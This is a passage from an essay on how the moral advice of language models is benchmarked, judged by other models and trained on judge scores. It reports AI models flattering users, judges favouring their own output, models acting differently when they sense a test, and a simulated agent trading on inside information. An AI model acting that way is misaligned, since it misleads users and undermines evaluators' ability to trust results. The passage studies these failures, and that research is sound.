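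Wasson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's moral judgements were transitive. This only partly supports the reply that people make trade-offs in practice, because transitive judgements give a ranking, and a weighted sum also needs a rate of exchange between criteria. Someone can consistently think that cruelty is worse than dishonesty without having any view about how many lies are as bad as one cruel act.

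### What averages hide

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, as researchers often do. Four of the five models now passed both the weakest test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in the earlier experiment. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that these models share stable and fairly human priorities.

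Gemini failed the mixture test on all 12 of its sets but passed it on its averages. The average of several mixtures is always a mixture, but a set doesn't have to be a mixture for its average with other sets to be one. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set of the model's choices.

Averaging scores over many cases can hide a harmful reply, even with a veto. Under MoReBench's rule, a system could score 90% on each of 1,000 questions even if one of its answers were reply C, which advises secretly sedating a dying man. A veto would reduce reply C's score to zero but lower the system's average only to 89.91%. The system would still rank above one that scored 89% on every question and never recommended anything harmful.

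Benchmark designers can avoid this by reporting the number of serious faults alongside the average and having people read the replies that contain them. Reporting the lowest score is less useful, because that score depends on how many cases the benchmark has and may only reflect a grading error.

Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a system commits a serious fault in one reply out of 1,000, a benchmark of 500 cases has about a 61% chance of finding none. Even if the cases are a fair sample of what people ask and the grading is perfect, 500 faultless replies are compatible with a true fault rate of almost 6 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that answers a million such questions would give seriously harmful advice to nearly 6,000 people.

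## Scoring by language models, and training on their scores

MoReBench's 500 public cases have 11,450 criteria, so grading one answer per case from each of 14 models takes about 160,000 yes-or-no judgements. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Researchers therefore give most of this work to model judges. Developers can also train models on the judges' scores, which makes the judges' mistakes matter much more.

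### What a model judge receives and returns

A judge that applies a rubric gets a response and one criterion at a time. For MoReBench, Chiu and colleagues instruct the judge to answer only yes or no to whether the response meets the criterion. For a rubric with 23 criteria, the judge does this 23 times without being asked whether the response is good advice.

Other judges compare whole responses. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) gave their judge a moral dilemma and two arguments about it. Their instructions list 15 qualities, such as whether the premises support the conclusion, whether the tone suits the issue, and whether the argument answers likely objections. The judge works through the list, then picks a winner or declares a tie on logic, rhetoric, dialectic (how well the argument helps resolve the issue) and overall quality. An overall verdict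 is harder to dispute than a grade on one criterion, because the judge may have weighed the 15 qualities in any way.

### Checking a judge against experts

Chiu and colleagues tested possible judges on 100 random MoReBench cases. Three models answered each case, and two experts independently decided whether each answer met each criterion. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 (kappa). For each of the 7,176 pairs of a response and a criterion, the researchers picked one expert's grade at random and treated it as correct.

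They measured the judges with a statistic called F1. Suppose an expert and a judge grade the same 100 pairs:

| | Expert: yes | Expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 60 | 10 |
| Judge: no | 10 | 20 |

Precision is the share of the judge's yeses that are right, here 60 out of 70. Recall is the share of the expert's yeses that the judge finds, also 60 out of 70. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that is low if either is low:

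F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 86% for "yes". The same calculation for "no" gives 20 out of 30, or 67%. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 76%, which is lower than the 80% agreement rate because macro-F1 counts the rarer answer as heavily as the common one. A judge that answered "yes" every time would agree with this expert on 70% of pairs but have a macro-F1 of 41%.

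Chiu and colleagues calculated five macro-F1 scores for each judge: one for each of the three models' answers, one for the cases in which a person wants advice, and one for those in which an AI has to act. They reported the lowest of the five, so that good grading of some models' answers couldn't mask poor grading of another's. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored highest, at 77.46%, and cost $156. GPT-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, scored 76.29% for $1.91, and the researchers chose it. The dozen judges in their main comparison all scored between 73% and 78%, and the most expensive, Gemini 2.5 Pro at $259, scored lower than GPT-oss-120b.

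When two graders answer yes equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, so the experts' kappa of 0.75 with each other corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 88%. The chosen judge therefore agrees with an expert noticeably less than another expert does, although the judge's figure is for the worst of five categories. The judge in the invented table has almost the same macro-F1 as the chosen judge, and it gets one criterion in five wrong.

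Judges of moral argument in other studies have similar accuracy. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes a test in which models had to recover the premises behind a published conclusion, and a judge matched their attempts with the originals. The researchers picked the judge that did best on a hand-labelled sample, and its kappa with the human rater was about 0.52. The twelve models' F1 scores ranged only from 0.39 to 0.51, and small differences between them deserve little trust when the judge is no more accurate than that.

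### Random and systematic errors

A judge that gets one criterion in five wrong can still produce a fairly accurate average. Suppose a system meets 14 of 20 equally weighted criteria in every case, and the judge makes mistakes at random at the rates in the table. It will miss about two of the 14 and wrongly credit about two of the other six. The score for a single case will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, but many of these errors cancel over 500 cases, leaving the average typically off by about 0.4 points.

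The judge's errors don't cancel completely when systems differ. At the same error rates, a system that really meets 90% of the criteria would score about 80%, and one that meets 50% would score about 60%. The judge ranks the two correctly but shows only about half the gap between them.

Systematic errors don't cancel out as a benchmark adds cases. Suppose each case has 20 equally weighted criteria, and in every case a judge gives a wordy system credit for one it didn't meet. That system's average will be 5 percentage points too high whether the benchmark has 50 cases or 50,000, which could easily put it above a better system with a plainer style.

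De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured several such tendencies. They used Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, as their judge and compared it with the larger Gemma-4 31B. They tested both on 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had rated, showing each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the small judge's choice in about 30% of pairs and the larger one's in about 10%. When the small judge picked the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the crowdworkers 78.5% of the time. It therefore picked their favourite consistently in only about 52% of all pairs, which is weaker than the paper's claim that it "rates argument quality like human annotators" might suggest.

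The small judge also favored longer arguments, even though it was instructed to ignore length. Among arguments about the same moral dilemma, being one standard deviation longer than average raised an argument's measured advantage over the others by 0.30 standard deviations.

Judges can also set very different thresholds. The researchers used ELEPHANT, a benchmark of 1,391 posts by people seeking advice on everyday situations, to measure how often a reply accepts the way a user frames the problem. If the daughter wrote, "I've decided Dad shouldn't know about the house, so how do I keep my brother quiet?", a reply that only suggested ways to silence the brother would accept her framing. The small judge flagged 5.2% of replies for this, and the larger judge flagged 54.3% of the same replies. The larger judge also flagged nearly every reply that the small one did, so the difference was mostly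 in strictness. Nobody had compared either judge's flags with human judgements on these posts, so we can't tell which figure is more accurate.

Judges may also favour their own writing. *Section 4b*, part of a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. The difference was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but an older and smaller model, Haiku 4.5, showed measurable favouritism. The test covers only the effect of telling the judge who wrote the transcript. A judge that isn't told could still prefer text in a familiar style.

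MoReBench offers a little evidence on whether a model favours its own output when judging, because GPT-oss-120b was both the judge and one of the models it scored. Its thinking traces scored below average on all five dimensions, so any favouritism was not enough to bring them up to the average.

### Model judges in current use

Philosophy Bench, created by Benedict Brady, puts models through 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales executive who demands confidential customer data before a deadline. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade by majority vote whether each response leans towards duty or towards the best outcome. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of user requests that would violate a principle of duty. xAI's Grok 4.2 leaned most towards outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most when instructed to favour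 one approach.

A majority vote of three judges is more accurate than a single judge only if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge erred on one response in five and their errors were unrelated, the majority would err on about one in ten. The three judges come from companies whose models the benchmark also scores, while xAI has no judge. The Decoder doesn't mention any human check of the votes.

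Most of these results describe a model's moral outlook, not the quality of its advice. Opus 4.7's 24% might seem a strength to a Kantian and a weakness to a utilitarian. The benchmark also reports how often models made outright mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5 family had the lowest rate, at 12.8%, but that figure depends much more than the others on whose standards the judges applied.

Developers use language models to judge whether their own models follow the principles they have set out. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, the company says the model was its "most aligned model to date" on an automated behavioural audit and scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution.

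*Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview report, describes the audit of that earlier model. Anthropic started with about 1,150 handwritten descriptions of situations and ran 2,300 sessions. In each, an investigator model played the user, invented the results of any tools, and could rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scored the behaviour on about 30 dimensions, including honesty and safety.

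The test of adherence to the constitution used the same setup. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, the investigator worked from 40 areas where the constitution's guidance differs from what any well-behaved model would do. The judge scored each transcript on 15 dimensions, from −3 (a clear violation) to +3 (complete alignment). The choice of areas was sensible, because a model couldn't score well just by being capable and polite. But a 0 could mean either that the conversation never touched on a dimension or that the model handled it competently and unremarkably, so an average near zero on honesty might come from ordinary honest replies or from conversations in which honesty never came up.

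People wrote the situations, but models conducted the conversations and graded them. Anthropic also includes reports from people who used a model in a pilot, and Claude's review of the assessment. The pilot reports can reveal problems that the audit missed, but they don't measure how often the judge graded a conversation correctly. Claude's review is weaker evidence because Claude may share the assumptions of the model under review.

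A high score means that a judge found the model's behaviour close to Anthropic's principles, which is the kind of claim LaCroix and Luccioni prefer. "Most aligned" is less specific, and readers could easily take it to mean "most ethical".

### When the score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, each response receives a score called a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a language model judge assigns the rewards, developers can train on questions that have no answer key.

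A judge's biases do more damage in training than in a benchmark. If a judge overrates long replies by 5 points, a benchmark will report some scores 5 points too high. Training a model on the same judge's scores will make it write longer replies. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue better about moral questions also learns to judge them better. They took dilemmas from four novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model found 185 dilemmas and translated each into logic, as a premise and two duties. A program then checked that each duty was compatible with the premise but that the two duties together were not. This removed cases with an easy compromise and left 156. (The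 sample dilemma in the instructions, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, would itself have failed, because its premise already states that he took the bread.)

The program could confirm that two duties conflict, but not which one matters more. That was left to the arguments and the judge.

Gemma-4 4B argued each dilemma from five moral perspectives in turn, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics, and wrote eight arguments per prompt. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order. Only the verdict on overall quality affected the reward.

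The researchers turned these results into a strength *s* for each argument, using the formula

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*ᵢ) + ν e^(*s*ⱼ))

where ν is a number above 1 that leaves room for ties. If two arguments are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins 40% of the time and they tie 20% of the time. To counter the judge's taste for length, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the strength of any argument that was longer than the average of its group of eight, and gave a bonus to shorter ones. Each argument's advantage was its adjusted strength minus the average of the other seven, and training made arguments with a positive advantage more likely.

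The researchers applied the training only to the visible answers, because training on the model's thinking trace could make the trace a less accurate record of how the model works.

### More decisive, but no wiser

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured consistency by reversing the order of the options in 680 ambiguous dilemmas from the MoralChoice benchmark and counting how often the model's verdict changed. They measured validity with three other tests, one of which was how often a reply accepts the user's framing.

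Another was moral sycophancy, or flattery about who is in the right. ELEPHANT has two versions of each post, told from opposite sides. For example, the daughter might write that her brother is cruel to insist on telling their father about the house, while the brother writes that his sister is wrong to hide it. A model that tells both of them they are right is sycophantic. In the last test, MORABLES, a model picks which of five morals fits a fable.

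| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing (model's own grading) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing (larger judge) | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

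Training halved how often the model changed its verdict and made its advice much more direct. The model also recognised ambiguity slightly more often, so it didn't achieve this by ignoring difficulty. But it remained about as sycophantic, accepted users' framing somewhat more often, and did worse on the fables.

The improvement in consistency also did not extend to judging other people's arguments. When the trained model acted as a judge, its choice depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

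The model's style changed more than its judgement. Between its first and second passes through the dilemmas, its use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, partly because its answers were longer. No other feature of style was more strongly linked to the reward. Words that introduce reasons or concessions, such as "because" and "though", became rarer. Sentences got shorter, and bullet points replaced headings and numbered lists. In an early answer about a state execution, the model wrote that a person has unconditional worth because they are rational. In a later one, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

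Most of these changes went in the same direction whichever moral theory the model had to use. Kantian vocabulary became rarer in the Kantian answers. The model had learned to sound confident rather than to prefer a particular theory.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the premises that are easiest to obtain, which are those the user has already supplied. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it by tracking the two changes together during training. A simpler explanation may be enough, since the judge compared arguments by how well they were made and the reward didn't depend on whether the verdict was right.

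Consistency is easy to get without training. When the researchers put four chosen examples of good answers in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict when the order changed in only 2.1% of the ambiguous cases, and its sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But by its own grading, it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies, up from 5.2%. It also called 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5.

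The study's evidence that judgement failed to improve is stronger than its evidence that judgement got worse. The losses are only a few percentage points, and the researchers used a single small model and trained each version of it once. They found the same pattern in two variations, one with dilemmas that a model invented and one in which the training also affected the model's thinking. Both variations were more sycophantic than the main version.

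The tests of validity are also imperfect, because finding the moral of a fable partly tests reading, and a user's framing is sometimes correct. A frontier model with a more reliable judge might do better, but a better judge of arguments would still not check the verdicts.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric could supply some of what this reward lacked, because its criteria can require specific content. Chiu and colleagues drew on work by Gunjal and colleagues, who proposed using rubrics as training rewards in fields where answers are hard to verify. Zhu and Lazar think models will need more philosophically rigorous training to learn to organise the considerations they already know into a good answer.

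But training on a rubric repeats the rubric's mistakes in every reply. Under the six-criterion rubric for the daughter's question, reply A earned 12 of 15 points and reply B earned 8. Suppose a model writes eight replies, seven like A and one like B, and training compares each reply's share of the points with the average share of the others. The seven each get an advantage of about +0.04, and the one like B gets −0.27. Training therefore makes replies like B rarer, even though only B explained how the father's own questions bear on what to tell him, a point the expert had marked as critically important. After enough rounds, the model might never ask about his questions.

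Criteria that every reply meets have no effect in this kind of training, because they raise all the rewards equally. If all eight replies mention the father's distress, the model learns nothing from that criterion. A model would rarely learn anything from the more general criteria that Zhu and Lazar produced, because responses met them about 95% of the time. It would learn more from narrow criteria, but some of the lessons would be odd, such as always bringing up the grant funding when a climber falls ill.

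An expert could give more weight to the criterion about the father's questions, but a model can learn to satisfy the criterion's wording without the attention the expert had in mind. It might add "Consider what your father has been asking" to every reply about a dying parent, including replies to people whose fathers can no longer speak.

### Flattery in moral advice

Sycophancy is a particular risk when the person who asks for advice also rates it, since most people like to hear that they are in the right. A paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026), cited by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, found that even one sycophantic exchange made users less willing to repair a conflict.

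Telling a model the same story from both sides is a good test for this, because it doesn't require a judge of moral quality. If the model tells both the daughter and her brother that they are right about the same disagreement, it has probably misled one of them, and a tester can find this out without deciding who is right. Swapping the order of two options reveals much less about moral judgement, because a model can give the same wrong answer in both orders.

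The two-sided test would be harder to use as a reward. A model that always sided with the absent person would never count as sycophantic, but its advice would be as unreliable as a sycophantic model's. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which presumably discourage people too much. A fairer reward would penalise a model whenever its verdict depended on who was telling the story.

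### The case for model judges

People who grade moral advice have biases too. They may like length and polish, and Meincke and colleagues found that a label naming the author shifted graders' choices by about seven percentage points. A defender of model judges can fairly argue that researchers discovered many of the faults described in this section only because model judges are so easy to examine.

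A researcher can show a model judge the same pair in both orders without the first showing affecting the second judgement. The researcher can also pad a response with filler, change one word of a criterion, or rerun the whole benchmark after correcting the instructions. If the $1.91 that Chiu and colleagues report covers their 7,176 test pairs, as it seems to, GPT-oss-120b could make all 160,000 judgements for about $43. It would be impractical to ask a panel of philosophers to regrade everything each time someone improved the wording. Model judges may also get better, if moral verdicts follow a pattern that a machine can learn from examples.

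But correcting a judge doesn't always correct the model that trains on its scores. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' length penalty removed the advantage of longer arguments within each group of eight written at the same time. The model's answers still grew from 780 words to 1,078 on average, because the penalty depended only on an argument's length relative to the others in its group, and all eight were getting longer together.

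A judge that passes a test can also behave differently on new material. The small judge's overall verdicts agreed most often with its verdicts on rhetoric when people had written the arguments, but they followed dialectic most closely and rhetoric least on the model's own arguments. Testing a judge on one kind of text therefore gives limited assurance about how it will judge another, and training keeps changing the text the model produces.

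Developers could deal with this by having people grade a fresh sample after each stage of training. The sample needn't be large. If experts regrade 400 of a judge's decisions and agree with 80% of them, the true rate of agreement is probably within about 4 percentage points of that. The experts would have to grade without seeing the judge's answers. Developers would also have to choose the experts carefully, because if they too prefer reply A for being long and orderly, they will agree with the judge and the developers will miss the error.

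## What the text of a response leaves out

Even a judge that never made mistakes could grade only what it received, usually the text of a reply. The text doesn't show why the system gave its advice, how the system would act if it had to make the decision itself, or what happened to the person who read the reply.

### Performance and competence

Suppose two advisers both tell the daughter to think about what her father has been asking. One has understood her difficulty, while the other says this to everyone who mentions a dying parent. Both show moral performance, meaning they produce morally acceptable outputs, but only the first shows moral competence, because only the first was responding to her situation. The difference matters when the next person writes about a mother who asks no questions because nobody has told her she is ill.

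Haas and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in their *Nature* paper. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they argue that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Nobody can check millions of replies, so developers need some reason to expect good advice in cases they never tested.

Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence:

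- A model may imitate moral reasoning without any process that resembles it, which they call the facsimile problem. Models have probably read the standard dilemmas, along with what philosophers wrote about them.
- Many considerations bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it's usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party.
- Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so an acceptable answer in one place may be unacceptable in another.

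The last difficulty affects tests of performance just as much, because it concerns which answers are acceptable. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve it, and suggest a global effort to build evaluations for particular cultures.

For the other two, they propose unfamiliar cases and controlled changes. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family tree, which a model is unlikely to have seen before. They also propose that testers change details of a case, some morally relevant and some not, and ask the same question in different formats. In one study they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words.

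Suppose a model advises the daughter to wait until her father asks about the house. A tester then adds that he could still stop the sale. The advice should now lean much more towards telling him, because silence would take a decision away from him. If the tester instead adds only that the family accepted the offer on a Tuesday, the advice should stay the same. A model that keeps its original advice both times isn't responding to the father's situation, while one that changes its advice both times is also responding to something irrelevant.

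Someone has to decide beforehand which details matter, and Dancy's holism makes this hard because a detail's relevance can depend on the rest of the case. The day being a Tuesday would matter if it was the father's wedding anniversary and he had asked his children not to discuss the house that day. A tester can handle this by writing out the whole case, but can't keep a general list of irrelevant details.

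### Finding what matters in a story

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that a third tested whether models can weigh the morally relevant features of a case. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information from which to extract those features.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments and tried to make this task harder in the second. In both, six models answered five questions about short moral stories: which features matter, how much each matters, why it matters, what to conclude, and what else one would need to know. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each story. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers.

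The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. For the second, the researchers took 30 unpublished narratives and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. They used the comparisons to estimate a strength for each model, with the human answers set at zero. Their method was similar to the one De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used for arguments, but without ties.

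At picking out the relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a strength of 0.14 on the published stories, which means it would win against people about 53% of the time. On the new stories its strength was −0.35, or about 41%. DeepSeek's V3 model fell from 54% to 47%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from roughly level with people to 45%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from people on the new stories.

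The models had less trouble with the later steps. None differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion about the new stories, and Gemini was better than people at noticing missing information.

The experiments can't show how much of the fall is due to the stories themselves. The second experiment also used new human answers and new assessors, so better human answers could explain part of the fall. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on stories it had rewritten. The assessors rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than the public's on any of the five questions. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this task, or the assessors couldn't tell that their answers were better, since an assessor who overlooks a fact in a story won't give an answer credit for finding it.

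The models are also old. Zhu and Lazar found that models from 2026 could list most of the considerations experts had in mind, at least when asked.

### Changing the context

Most moral benchmarks are written as if the person asking is calm. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests whether emotion affects how acceptable seven models rate an act. Smaller models' ratings shifted more than larger models' on both datasets.

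*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares plain scenarios about breaking a rule with versions that add information about consequences, emotions or relationships. The additions typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. Information about consequences had the largest average effect.

Not all of these shifts are errors. A utilitarian would expect a model to change its answer when it is told that breaking a rule would help people. Emotional details can be relevant too, since the daughter's distress affects how someone should speak to her, even if it doesn't affect whether her father has a right to know. The size of a shift is therefore hard to interpret without first deciding whether the model should have shifted.

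A change is easier to judge when it is irrelevant under every moral theory, as when saving a pedestrian is relabelled from option 1 to option A. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used Moral Machine scenarios and altered only the labels attached to the options. Even subtle alterations could change which moral preferences the models appeared to have, though some of those models are now old.

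### Questioning a justification

Another way to test a model's reasons is to ask it to defend its answer. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) did this with nine models and 200 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice. They used the philosopher Douglas Walton's work on common patterns of argument and the particular questions a critic can ask about each. If someone argues that the daughter should tell her father because he will otherwise hear it from a neighbour, a critic can ask how likely that is and whether hearing it that way would be worse.

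The test has four steps:

1. A model gives a verdict on a dilemma and justifies it. The researchers also record the reasoning that came before the verdict, where they can get it.
2. A model judge identifies the pattern of argument and adapts Walton's questions to the case.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two model judges score the defence on whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant, and whether they give enough support to the conclusion.

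The verdict itself earns no points, so a Kantian and a utilitarian could both do well.

In 89.6% of cases, the judges agreed on whether a defence had failed any criterion, and people settled the rest. Only about 18% of defences failed, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. The judges' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.65.

GPT-5.4 had failures in only 1.0% of its defences, but it was also one of the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the other judge, had failures in 54.8%. Weak defences contained more words such as "might" and more expressions of doubt, but only 2.1% of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument.

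A good adviser should sometimes back down a little. If the daughter's adviser had assumed her father could understand the news, and a question exposed that assumption, the honest response would be to qualify the advice. Henselmans and colleagues recognise that their scoring can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one.

They also conclude that their results count against the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, according to which an imitation of moral reasoning should collapse under questioning. But Walton's questions follow known patterns, and a model trained on millions of arguments has probably seen many good answers to them. Answering them well shows that a model can defend a verdict well, but it is weaker evidence that the model's argument produced the verdict.

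In the same study, the justification used the same pattern of argument as the earlier reasoning in only 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the patterns in the reasoning and 16% of those in the justifications. A single judge classified the arguments, and its mistakes could explain some of the mismatches, but random mistakes wouldn't easily double the share of one pattern. A grader who read only the justifications could think these models gave more weight to consequences than their reasoning suggests.

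### Looking inside a model

If a model's explanations can be misleading, researchers might do better to examine the computation that produced the answer. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) does this for 14 fairly small models whose internal workings can be inspected.

Researchers looked for attention heads that affect a model's moral answers. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier words. To test a head, the researchers copied its output on one prompt into the model's run on a nearly identical prompt and checked whether the answer changed. For example, one prompt in a moral pair might be about comforting a crying child and the other about mocking the child.

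A head that changes the answer could be responding to moral content, to any judgement of conduct, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt. To tell these apart, the researchers added pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and showed every pair with and without the word "morally". Five annotators checked each pair without knowing its category.

The heads the researchers had found mattered about as much for the other norms as for moral ones. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on both kinds of pair (a ratio of 1.00), and without it the ratio was 0.90. When the researchers removed the heads' output while the models judged 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios shrank by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten randomly chosen heads.

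The researchers also examined "features", which are patterns that a separate program learns to pick out of a model's internal activity. The features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to the prompt's subject.

This doesn't show that the models lack moral competence. Psychologists disagree about whether people also use one general ability to judge both a theft and a rude remark. The models could also tell the standards apart. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had little influence on the verdict in seven of the eight models tested, where removing the direction that carried it weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2% to 11%.

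Given the study's results, finding a "moral" component in a model does not prove that the model responded on moral grounds, because the component may be detecting a word. The study also covers only phrases of a few words, in models with at most 14 billion parameters. Nobody could yet use these methods to explain why a leading model gave the daughter reply A.

### What models say and what they do

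A system can give good advice and still act badly. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. He points out that people who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the quickest way to do it. Snoswell and colleagues think current models understand morality far better than they behave.

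Asking a model what it would do is one way to look for a gap. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes 432 situations in which someone sees a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative commit a crime. Six models answered three questions about each: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

All six models usually classified reporting a crime as right, with median rates above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the criminal was close to them. When a best friend burgled a house, OpenAI's o3-mini classified reporting him as right but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing it. The models' own stated decisions were closer than these predictions to what they classified as right.

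Predicting that people will be loyal to family is consistent with saying that they should report an offence, because people often fail to do what they should. The researchers nevertheless see an inconsistency in models that predict human loyalty and don't act on it. The models might be too rigid about reporting family members for minor offences, but that is a moral criticism and needs a moral argument. The models also only wrote "I would report it" and did not report anyone.

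Simulated jobs come closer to testing how a model acts. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans gave the nine models from the argumentation study three such jobs. In one, a support agent is told to recommend upgrades that suit a customer's needs, and the customer is elderly, confused and worried about money. The other two involve a chemical leak and a question about a financial company's use of data.

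The researchers wrote five versions of each job that differed only in wording. They also raised the stakes in five steps, from a trivial extra fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each combination 100 times and calculated four scores:

- Stability is high if rewording doesn't change how often the model chooses an action.
- Monotonicity is high if the model's choices move in one direction as the stakes rise, without going back and forth.
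- Decisiveness is high if the model doesn't choose as though tossing a coin. If it recommends the upgrade with probability *p*, the score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the five levels. A model that recommends it half the time gets 0, and one that recommends it 90% of the time gets 0.64.
- Pareto viability is high if the model picks the right option once everyone involved wants the same thing and the rules allow it.

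The coherence score for a job is the fourth root of the product of these scores, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. This table sets the average coherence scores beside the results of the argumentation study:

| Model | Defences with a failure | Coherence score | Largest shift from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.53 | 97 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.73 | 55 points |
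| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.61 | 75 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.66 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.61 | 77 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.67 | 46 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.68 | 73 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.70 | 99 points |

GPT-5.4 was the best at defending its verdicts but the least coherent in its decisions. Across nine models and three jobs, the rank correlation between the two abilities was about −0.5. This sample is too small to show that models better at one are generally worse at the other, but it gives no evidence that models that argue well also decide consistently.

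The shifts from rewording are the most worrying result. Wording could tip a person who found two options equally good, but a shift of 99 points means that a model almost always took an action under one wording and almost never under another. Libert and colleagues suggest that such systems are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with a set of values. Three jobs are too little evidence for that claim, especially as some models were almost perfectly coherent in the chemical leak.

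An agent can also be coherent without being good. In the financial job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the information almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instructions not to disclose it in 85% to 90% of runs, yet their coherence scores were nearly the same, at 0.81 and 0.80. An agent that always sold the confused customer the upgrade, unless everyone involved agreed that it shouldn't, would get a perfect 1, even when the upgrade cost half the customer's pension.

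A model's conduct can also depend on settings unrelated to the question. Libert and colleagues ran an older simulation in which an agent can trade illegally on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5.3% of runs at the most predictable output setting and in 53.3% at a more random one. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet refused at every setting. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

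### Judging the advice alone

Someone could object that none of this matters to the daughter. She needs good advice, and its quality doesn't depend on what produced it. Wimsatt and Beardsley argued similarly that a poem shouldn't be judged by the poet's intentions.

Lazar's favourable view of current models gives this objection some support. He thinks they are probably better at moral reasoning than the average person, and that anyone who takes a personal dilemma to one of the best models will almost certainly get a more sensible answer than most people would give. He invites people to try this, which is a fair test of the answers but can't show what produced them.

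Judging the text alone is enough when someone will read it and weigh its reasons before acting. A hospice that wants a leaflet on talking to dying relatives can have a model draft it, ask nurses and families to correct it, and print the result, so that every family reads the same corrected text. Judging the text is also enough when a person uses a model to suggest considerations she may have missed, because she can reject the ones that don't apply.

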